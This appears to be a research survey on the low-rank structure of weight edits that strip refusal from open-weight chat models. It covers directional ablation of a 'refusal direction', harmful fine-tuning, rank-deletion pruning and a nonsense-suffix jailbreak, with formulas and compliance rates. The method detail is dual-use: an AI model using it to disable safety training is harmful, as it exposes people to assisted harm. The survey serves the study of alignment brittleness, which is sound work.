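# Low-rank structure of weight updates that remove refusal behaviour

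## Refusal, weight updates and matrix rank

Refusal means that a chat model declines to answer a request. Developers teach their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, mostly late in training. Many developers also publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can change its weights, and a very small change is often enough to make the model stop refusing.

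People remove refusal from a chat model's weights in two main ways. Harmful fine-tuning trains a finished chat model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Directional ablation needs no further training. It edits the weights so that they can no longer write to one particular direction in the model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that such a direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Both changes are small, but the size of a matrix can be measured in several ways, and an update with tiny entries can still have full rank.

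### Where a weight update acts

Almost all chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, does some computation, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. Layers pass information to each other only through this sum, so changing what one matrix adds changes what every later layer can read.

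The example here is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

A model of this kind first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. But base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to each of three base models, which refused 48% of them on average; the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Transcripts of earlier chatbots in the pretraining text could explain some of this, but LLaMA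 1 7B, one of the three base models, refused about half the requests despite learning from text that predates ChatGPT. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that a newer base model's replies tend towards refusal or compliance depending on their opening words.

It is less clear how much post-training changes the mechanism behind refusal. Kissane and colleagues found that chat training strengthened a refusal direction the base model already used in two of their three models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that base and post-trained models have different refusal directions, and that the post-trained model's direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction does not work reliably in the post-trained model. These results are compatible because a chat model can inherit some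 refusal and also acquire a new representation of it. An update that removes refusal therefore need not be the reverse of the update that installed it.

With both sets of weights in hand, nobody has to guess what an update did. For each weight matrix, subtract the original from the changed one:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

The weight update ΔW is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, stress that computing ΔW requires no access to the training data, which developers often keep private. They counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the sharing site Hugging Face by July 2025. Anyone with the original weights can compute ΔW for any of these versions exactly, up to the rounding of the stored numbers.

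### Rank, singular directions and stable rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. The row's dot product with the input measures how much of one pattern the input contains. The output is the column scaled by that number, so every output lies along the same line.

Every matrix splits into a sum of such rank-one pieces:

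ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a unit vector giving an input direction, and each uᵢ is a unit vector giving an output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The pairs are called the singular directions of the matrix. The singular value σᵢ is the factor by which the matrix scales input along vᵢ to produce output along uᵢ. By convention, the pairs are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

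Rank counts every direction in a weight update equally, however faint it is. An update with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3. Stable rank accounts for strength by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value, which here gives (9 + 1 + 1)/9 = 11/9, or about 1.2. The update writes to three directions, but most of its strength lies in one. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes that stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and, unlike rank, varies continuously with the matrix.

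The difference between rank and stable rank grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 update with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01 has rank 4,096, the largest possible, but its stable rank is about 1.4.

Some researchers instead count the directions needed to account for a stated share (often 90%) of the sum of the squared singular values. In the small example, the first direction accounts for 9/11 (82%) of the sum and the first two account for 91%, so the count is two. The same update therefore has "rank" 3, 2 or 1.2 depending on the definition, and figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

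These measures don't capture how much a direction affects behaviour, because a direction with a small singular value can matter a great deal if later layers respond to it strongly. Still, there is some evidence that the directions with large singular values are the ones to examine. Zhong and Raghunathan studied models with a hidden trigger that switched off their safety training, and monitored the top 20 singular directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The method flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the model they examined most closely, however, the direction that cleanly picked out the trigger ranked only twelfth in its matrix.

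### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight and sets no limit on the rank of the update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper kind, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains only an update of the form

ΔW = BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The product cannot have a rank above r, which the person training the adapter chooses in advance. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. After training, one can add BA to W₀ once and for all, and the result is an ordinary set of weights of the same size as before.

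For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven large matrices, whose sizes follow from the width of the residual stream, the feed-forward width of 14,336, and the number and size of the attention heads. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, each with dimension 128.

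| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Numbers in a rank-one adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

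Over 32 layers that comes to 2,621,440 numbers, about 0.03% of the model's 8.03 billion. (The query matrix alone has 16.8 million weights, and its rank-one adapter has 8,192.)

The rank-one adapter makes 224 separate rank-one changes, one for each matrix, and each change has its own row and column vectors. Their combined effect on what the model computes is not rank-one, because the layers are nonlinear and each layer works on the altered output of the layers before it.

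### Sufficient rank, observed rank and free choices

Discussions of how small an update is tend to run three quantities together.

*Sufficient rank* is the lowest rank at which some update produces the behaviour. A single success at a given rank sets an upper limit on it. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the model scored 73.4% at rank one and 73.5% at rank 64 on turning questions into database queries, and 91.3% and 91.4% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A failure is weaker evidence for a lower limit, because a better training run at the same rank might have succeeded. Sufficient rank also depends on the task and on which matrices the adapter covers. With the query matrix alone, rank one did somewhat worse than rank four on the database task. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to be enough for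 every task, and gave the example of a model that has to work in a language it was not pretrained on. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that ranks of 16 to 64 tended to fall short for programming.

*Observed rank* is the rank of the update that unrestricted training produces, and it is usually very high. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found that nearly every weight difference was at or close to full rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* tracked Llama-2-7B during further training on code and counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in ΔW. Even at the earliest checkpoint, this number was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

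*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* notes that full fine-tuning usually finds high-rank solutions but that low-rank ones may also exist, so a high-rank update does not show that fine-tuning needs all those directions. It also notes that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. A full-rank update may therefore consist of a few useful directions plus a lot of residue from training, but its rank alone is not enough to tell. *Behemoth* (2026) tested observed rank as a guide in a small model whose matrices had a full rank of 256. After full fine-tuning to change one fact, fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the update. A rank-64 adapter on a single block of layers could make the same edit, while a rank-32 adapter generally needed several blocks. These numbers are fairly close, but the paper still concludes that observed rank is unhelpful for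 choosing an adapter's rank, because updates of quite different dimension gave much the same result.

The number of weights an update changes does not determine its rank, either. A matrix with ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has few non-zero entries and full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has rank one. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found sparse updates with nearly full rank in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same, yet in the four models whose ranks they measured, the updates' average rank was over 99% of the maximum. The count of unchanged weights depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) set the threshold at 1% of the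 standard deviation of the original weights, found no weight that had moved that far, and describes its update as tiny shifts spread diffusely across the weights.

*Free choices* are the numbers that a person or the training process can set. There can be far fewer of them than in an ordinary rank-one adapter. One variant, LoRA-XS, takes its rows and columns from the singular directions of the original weights and trains only how to combine them. At rank one, it trains a single number per matrix. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the total at 196 for Qwen2.5-7B, against about 2.5 million for an ordinary rank-one adapter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the total further by making many matrices share the same few numbers. Using reinforcement learning on 13 numbers, they raised the score of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B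 on school-level maths problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked answers reached only 83%. A separate table in the paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, starts the same model at 88.2%, so the size of the gain depends on the set-up.

Thirteen numbers can do this only because they select from a set of changes already determined by the original model's weights and some fixed random matrices. A small number of trained parameters doesn't imply low rank, however. *RandLoRA* (2025) 

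builds full-rank adapters from a small set of trained numbers. Directional ablation alters matrices throughout the model, but the whole edit follows from one untrained vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B.

The first question about removing refusal is how small the weight change can be, in rank and in number of free parameters, while still stopping the model from refusing. The second is whether fine-tuning and ablation make the same change. Two edited models may answer the same harmful requests even though their updates write to different directions, so answering the second question requires comparing their weights and residual streams, not just their behaviour.

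## Directional ablation as a rank-one edit

Directional ablation came out of research into how refusal works inside a model. The researchers first looked for a circuit, the particular attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal. They found the rough outline of one but learned little from it, according to the forum post that announced their result, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests produce one shared feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

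Earlier researchers had already treated concepts as directions. Some had steered models by adding these directions to the activations, and others had erased grammatical categories from every layer of a model. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controls refusal and introduced a way to delete it permanently from the weights. A supervisor of the project later commented under the post that people often wrongly credit the work with inventing steering. In the same comment, the supervisor counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names.

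### Estimating the refusal direction

The estimate is a subtraction. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt, and averaged the vectors within each group:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The second line scales r to length one. Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic and wording, and keeps what differs systematically between the groups. The method's weakness is that r therefore also includes any other consistent difference between the harmful and harmless requests, such as tone.

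Each layer and token position gives its own r, so the method produces many candidates. Arditi and colleagues used separate validation prompts to pick one per model. They wanted a direction whose removal suppressed refusal but barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and whose addition induced refusal. They also excluded candidates from layers so late that removing them might only block the opening words of a standard refusal. The edited Llama-3 8B can still produce "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat it, so the edit does more than suppress a stock phrase.

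The direction was found by searching for one that works, so the result shows that at least one such direction exists in each model. The paper calls itself an existence proof and doesn't argue that the difference of means is the best estimate.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They found that in four base models, harmful prompts already activate the direction taken from the corresponding chat model about as strongly as they do in the chat model itself, which suggests the same. The name "refusal direction" is therefore best read as describing the effect of removing the direction.

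### Removing the direction and adding it

The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. To remove the direction while a model runs, one replaces every residual stream vector x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Here r̂ᵀx, the dot product of r̂ and x, measures how far x extends along r̂. Subtracting (r̂ᵀx)r̂ from x leaves a vector perpendicular to r̂. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token position, then gave each model 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set.

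The intervention sharply reduced refusal rates across the 13 models, which refused nearly all of the requests without it. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%.

That refusal rate comes from a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", which doesn't measure whether the answer is harmful. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, labelled 97% of Llama-3 8B's answers safe before ablation and 15% after. So at least 14 of the 100 answers after ablation contained no refusal phrase but were still labelled safe. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

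Disagreements of this kind are common. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with a later version of the same classifier on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of these the classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no refusal phrase. A refusal rate near zero therefore doesn't mean that nearly every answer is harmful.

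In the reverse test, Arditi and colleagues added the vector r, at its original length, to the residual stream at a single layer. The models then refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Adding the direction induced refusal much more strongly in some models than in others. The researchers measured the log-odds that a model would begin its answer to a validation prompt with a refusal, where zero means an even chance. Adding the direction brought the average to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which is near certainty, but only to 0.1 in Llama-3 70B. The paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but the evidence that it is necessary is more consistent across models than the evidence that it is sufficient. Later researchers have found models in which removing one direction is not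 enough to remove refusal.

The main effect has held up in newer models. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ablated five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, four of which were not in the original study. Average refusal fell from 90% to 6%, as scored by a language model instead of a phrase list. For two models, they used a variant that shrinks the component along r̂ by a chosen fraction instead of deleting it.

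### From activations to weights

Removing a direction at run time requires extra computation at every layer. The same result is available from a one-off change to the weights. Take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream and turns an input t into an output Wt. Deleting the part of the output along r̂ gives

Wt − r̂(r̂ᵀWt) = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on t, so one can compute it once and store it in place of W:

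W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

ΔW = W′ − W = −r̂(r̂ᵀW)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The product r̂ᵀW is a row vector with one entry per input coordinate, and each entry is how much the output changes along r̂ when that coordinate increases by one.

A small example makes this concrete. Let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then

r̂ᵀW = (0.6×1 + 0.8×3, 0.6×2 + 0.8×1) = (3, 2)

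Multiplying the column r̂ by this row and changing the sign gives the update, and adding the update to W gives the edited matrix:

ΔW = −[[1.8, 1.2], [2.4, 1.6]]

W′ = [[−0.8, 0.8], [0.6, −0.6]]

The component of W′ along r̂ is now zero for both inputs: 0.6×(−0.8) + 0.8×0.6 = 0, and likewise for the other column.

The edit affects some inputs much more than others. The original matrix sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 4), which is five times r̂, so the edited matrix sends it to zero. The original matrix sends (2, −3) to (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to r̂, so the edit leaves that output unchanged. For the input (1, 0), the edit removes only part of the output, changing it from (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6).

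Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights this way is exactly equivalent to removing the direction at run time, provided the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so it stays perpendicular to r̂ as long as every term is. If even one matrix is left out, it can add the direction back to the input of all later layers. When the edit is complete, the refusal rates measured at run time also apply to the edited weights, up to rounding.

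The update also has exactly the form of a rank-one LoRA adapter, ΔW = BA, with

B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW

Anyone could save the edit as an adapter file and load it like a trained adapter. In the models where ablation works, removing refusal therefore requires at most a rank-one update to each writing matrix. The only lower rank is zero, which leaves the matrix unchanged. Fine-tuning would not necessarily find this rank-one update, or any other, because training produces its update in a different way.

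### One direction, many matrices

Arditi and colleagues describe the method as a "rank-one weight edit", which is accurate for each matrix, but the edit changes many matrices. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, it changes the 65 matrices that write to the residual stream. These are the embedding, which supplies each token's initial vector, and the attention output and feed-forward down matrices in each of the 32 layers. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices only read from the stream, so the edit leaves them unchanged.

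The 65 edited matrices hold about 2.9 billion weights, more than a third of the model, given the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Ablation changes nearly all of these weights, because r̂ and r̂ᵀW generally have few zeros.

Most of the changes are tiny, though. Ablating a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would remove, on average, 1/4,096 of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two-dimensional example is misleading in this respect, because the edit there removes 13/15 of that sum. The refusal direction is not random, so the true share could be larger or smaller in any given matrix.

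The only free choice in all of these changes is r̂. The column is the same in every matrix apart from its sign, and the existing weights determine both the row and the strength of the edit needed to make the component along r̂ exactly zero. Because r̂ must have length one, its 4,096 numbers have 4,095 degrees of freedom.

Training a rank-one adapter sets far more numbers than directional ablation does, because each matrix gets its own column and row. The total is 851,968 numbers for the 64 writing matrices inside the layers, or the 2,621,440 counted earlier for all seven large matrices in each layer. The possible ablation edits to those 64 matrices are a very small subset of the possible rank-one adapters.

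Counts like these depend on what one treats as given. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) trained a rank-one adapter on LLaMA3-8B, froze its rows and columns, and then retrained only a single strength for each matrix. With those 224 numbers retrained, the model averaged 87.5% on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, against 87.2% with the full adapter. But the first training run had already found the rows and columns, so 224 understates what the model had to learn. Similarly, no one trains the 4,096 numbers in r̂, but they contain information from the two sets of prompts, and the search among candidates adds a little more.

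### What the edited models can do

Arditi and colleagues also tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that includes a classifier for detecting compliant answers. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's request.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
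|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

(Each figure is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.)

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. The wording doesn't fully explain the gap, because the edited Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of the requests when given Llama-2's system prompt. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B had an average compliance rate of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. In Llama-2, at least, instructions in the prompt can still prevent harmful answers after the edit, so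 the edit doesn't remove every way the model can refuse.

The edit left general abilities mostly intact, and scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than one percentage point on average across the 13 models. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B, which went from 48.1% to 41.8% on school-level maths problems. All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's tendency to push back may help it answer correctly. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version gave reasons for the secrecy. This fits the suspicion that the direction represents something broader than refusal.

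### The original comparison with fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with two other ways of removing refusal from Llama-3 8B. The first was harmful fine-tuning, which trained a rank-16 adapter on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The second was subtracting r from the residual stream at one layer. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, so it is equivalent to changing a bias (a constant vector that a layer adds) and leaves the weight matrices unchanged.

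| Change to Llama-3 8B | Refusal rate | Answers judged safe | Loss on web text | Loss on the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. The last column uses answers that the unedited model gave to harmless requests, so a rise there means the changed model has drifted from its former behaviour. Ablation caused the least drift and subtraction the most. Subtraction shifts harmless activations as far as harmful ones, which pushes them outside their usual range, while ablation removes only the component they already have along r̂.

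Fine-tuning produced fewer answers that the classifier labelled safe, 8% against 15%, but with 100 prompts that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The losses are also an imperfect measure of damage. On a set of ordinary instructions and answers, fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.912 to 1.626, perhaps because the training answers resembled those in that set.

This single fine-tuning run, on one model and at one rank, shows that the two methods can have much the same effect on refusal but different side effects. Arditi and colleagues did not compare the fine-tuned weights with the ablated ones, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the two methods make the same change inside the model.

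### Four tests of whether two edits are the same

The easiest test is whether the two edited models behave the same. This means comparing their refusal rates on the same harmful requests, and ideally also the content of their answers and their scores on harmless tasks. A match on refusal rate alone establishes little. In the table above, ablation, subtraction and fine-tuning all end within one percentage point of each other, even though subtraction doesn't change any weight matrix.

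A comparison of the updates themselves is more demanding. Ablation writes to a single output direction, r̂, in every matrix it changes. For a fine-tuned update, one can compute the share of its squared size that lies along the same direction:

‖r̂ᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

The numerator is the squared length of the row r̂ᵀΔW, and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. For ablation, the share is exactly one. For a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, it averages 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. A fine-tuned update's share along r̂ could therefore be 50 times this average, and about 99% of the sum would still come from other directions.

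Two training runs on the same task also produce different updates, so a fair comparison between an ablation edit and a fine-tuned update needs a baseline. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between the leading directions of different adapters on a scale from zero to one. In GPT-3, a rank-eight and a rank-64 adapter for the same task overlapped substantially in their top direction but much less in the rest. They compared input directions, but the same calculation works for output directions. If two fine-tuned updates share only about one direction, we shouldn't expect an ablation edit to share more with either of them.

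Two updates with the same output direction can still differ in their rows. In the small example, an update with column r̂ and row (2, −3) would write along r̂, but it would respond most strongly to an input whose output ablation does not change. Glass and colleagues found a real case of this. When they trained ablated models further, the new update along r̂ was almost perpendicular to the row that ablation had deleted.

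The opposite error is possible as well. Suppose an update leaves the writing matrices alone and stops every matrix that reads from the stream from responding to r̂:

W′ = W(I − r̂r̂ᵀ), so ΔW = −(Wr̂)r̂ᵀ

This edit is also rank one per matrix, but r̂ is now its input direction instead of its output direction. Later layers would behave much as if the refusal direction were absent, apart from the rescaling that a transformer applies before each layer. The two edits would look different in a test of output directions, even though they have nearly the same effect on the computation.

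One can also compare the edits' effects on activations by running the original model and both edited models on the same text, subtracting the original's residual stream from each of the others, and checking whether the two shifts point the same way. The text has to be the same because if the models processed their own, different answers, the different words would themselves change the activations.

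A similar shift can occur without any change to the weights. Arditi and colleagues found a string of nonsense text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Attention heads that normally attend to the request attended to the string instead.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared ablated and fine-tuned models more broadly, by how each model arranges many prompts relative to one another. They cautioned that similarity scores alone can't establish whether a model has kept or lost its representations of safety.

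The remaining test is whether the same repair works on both models. Adding r̂(r̂ᵀW) back to each matrix completely repairs an ablated model. This requires the original weights, because the edit erased the row r̂ᵀW. If a fine-tuned model had lost refusal only because it no longer wrote along r̂, restoring that component should bring refusal back too. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original refusal direction, refusal recovered strongly in ablated models but hardly at all in models after harmful fine-tuning.

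A repair that works on only one of the two models is good evidence that their edits differ, but one that works on both is weaker evidence that the edits match, because a powerful enough repair can compensate for many kinds of damage. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in fine-tuned models by replacing the entire residual stream at one layer with the original model's. They then froze every layer up to that point and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, and refusal still fell to nearly zero. Training could therefore remove refusal without changing the layers up to the point where the repair worked.

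## Deleting safety-related ranks from the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to measure safety in ranks, a few months before directional ablation appeared. They looked for the smallest part of each weight matrix that a chat model needs to refuse harmful requests but doesn't need for ordinary work. They estimated it at about 2.5% of the ranks, or about 3% of the individual weights. Its small size might help explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily.

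### How the method picks ranks

The method starts from what a matrix does on real text. The researchers ran the model on harmful requests paired with its own refusals, and recorded the inputs that reached each matrix W during the refusals. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix X, the outputs are WX. They then looked for the matrix Ŵ of some low rank k that comes closest to producing the same outputs, meaning the one that minimises

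‖WX − ŴX‖²

The solution uses the top k output singular directions of WX. With these directions as the columns of U, it is

Ŵ = ΠW, where Π = UUᵀ

Multiplying by Π keeps the part of an output that lies along the k directions and discards the rest.

The researchers computed one such projection from refusals, Πₛ, and another from answers to ordinary instructions, Πᵤ. They combined them into the update

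ΔW = −(I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

Πₛ picks out the part of the matrix's output that matters most in refusals. Multiplying by I − Πᵤ then removes anything along the ordinary-task directions, and the update subtracts what remains. The update's rank can't exceed the number of directions in Πₛ. For any input, the edit leaves the matrix's output along the ordinary-task directions unchanged.

The two-by-two matrix from the previous section, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), shows the difference from ablation. Let the only safety direction be (0.6, 0.8), the direction ablated there, and let the only ordinary-task direction be (1, 0). Then

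ΔW = −[[0, 0], [2.4, 1.6]]

W′ = [[1, 2], [0.6, −0.6]]

The first row is unchanged, whereas ablation changed both rows. The input (1, 1) originally gave (3, 4) and now gives (3, 0); after ablation, it gave (0, 0). Ablation is the special case in which Πₛ is r̂r̂ᵀ in every writing matrix and there are no ordinary-task directions to protect.

The researchers estimated how much zeroing each individual weight would change the model's loss on refusals and on ordinary answers. They then zeroed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

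### What the deletions did

Wei and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B on 100 harmful requests, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. They measured ordinary ability as average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests. Three of the tests offer two answer options per question and the other three mostly offer four, so random guessing would score about 37.5%.

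| Model and deletion | Refusal rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | about 100% | 58% |
| 7B, at most 6 ranks per matrix | 29–35% | 57–59% |
| 7B, at most 96 ranks per matrix | 32–33% | 59% |
| 7B, 2.4% of individual weights | 8% | 51% |
| 13B, at most 120 ranks per matrix, four milder edits | 59–70% | 60–62% |
| 13B, at most 120 ranks per matrix, strongest edit | 9% | 52% |

The 2.5% figure is an upper bound. The 7B model's matrices have up to 4,096 ranks, and the researchers reported edits that removed fewer than 100. Edits of at most six ranks, about 0.15% of the total, removed as much refusal as edits of up to 96. Six is therefore a better upper bound on the rank needed, at least for removing about two thirds of refusals in one model.

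Deleting individual weights removed more refusals but reduced the 7B model's accuracy margin over guessing by a third. In the 13B model, no reported rank deletion removed most refusals while keeping accuracy at 60%.

The edited models were even less likely to refuse under deliberate attack. Attacks using a string of nonsense text designed to defeat refusal succeeded on 97% or 98% of requests to the six-rank versions of the 7B model. But these tests also left out the system prompt, which the ordinary test included. Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt can restore much of Llama-2's tendency to refuse after ablation, so its absence may account for part of the difference.

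Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the projection method on Llama-2 7B. The refusal rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on a different set of ability tests fell from 52.2% to 49.3%. Zeroing 2.95% of individual weights lowered refusal to 9% and accuracy to 47.1%. They used the same model and the same kind of phrase matching as the original study, so their results confirm its finding but don't extend it to other models.

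Phrase matching is especially unreliable for deletions, because a model that outputs gibberish also produces no refusal phrases. A deletion can also change how a model words its refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that removing selected neurons from Qwen3-VL-32B lowered refusals by 28 percentage points under phrase matching, but by only 4.5 points according to a judge. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), switching off 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of the answer to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with almost none of them. Neither experiment used Wei and colleagues' rank method, but both suggest that the refusal rates in the table are lower limits.

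### Many directions instead of one

Removing six ranks per matrix is still a much larger edit than ablation. Wei and colleagues edited all seven large matrices in each layer, or 224 in the 7B model, and chose directions separately for each one. That allows up to 1,344 output directions, compared with one for ablation. The edit would take about 15 million numbers if saved as an adapter, although the researchers trained none of them.

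Most of these directions can't be compared with r̂ because five of the seven matrices don't write to the residual stream. Wei and colleagues couldn't check whether the directions deleted from the other two resembled r̂, because r̂ had not yet been identified.

Which directions are deleted matters at least as much as how many. When the researchers deleted only the top safety rank from each matrix, without protecting the directions used for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to 38%, no better than guessing. Ablation also deletes one direction from each matrix it edits, yet it barely affects most abilities.

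The likely reason is that the two methods isolate different things. The top safety rank contributes the most output while the model writes a refusal, and writing a refusal takes grammar and vocabulary as well as caution. Most of what harmful and harmless prompts share cancels out in the refusal direction. Subtracting the ordinary-task directions has a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' method.

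### Directions that serve safety and everything else

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested the assumption, which underlies several proposed defences, that the weight change that makes a model safe lies in a particular subspace (the set of all combinations of some chosen directions). If it did, a developer could protect that subspace during later fine-tuning, or filter harmful changes out of it.

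One experiment used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and decomposed the difference into singular directions. They then fine-tuned the chat model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers, without limiting the rank of the updates. They kept only the part of each update whose output lay along the top directions of the base-to-chat difference, and added that part to the chat model.

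If those directions were specific to safety, they should have contained more of the harmful update than of the maths update. They did not. A quarter of the directions held roughly a quarter of either update's squared size, whether the researchers took the top quarter or a random one. The top quarter did have more effect on behaviour, but for both kinds of update:

| Model and measure | Chat model | With top quarter | With random quarter | With whole update |
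|---|---|---|---|---|
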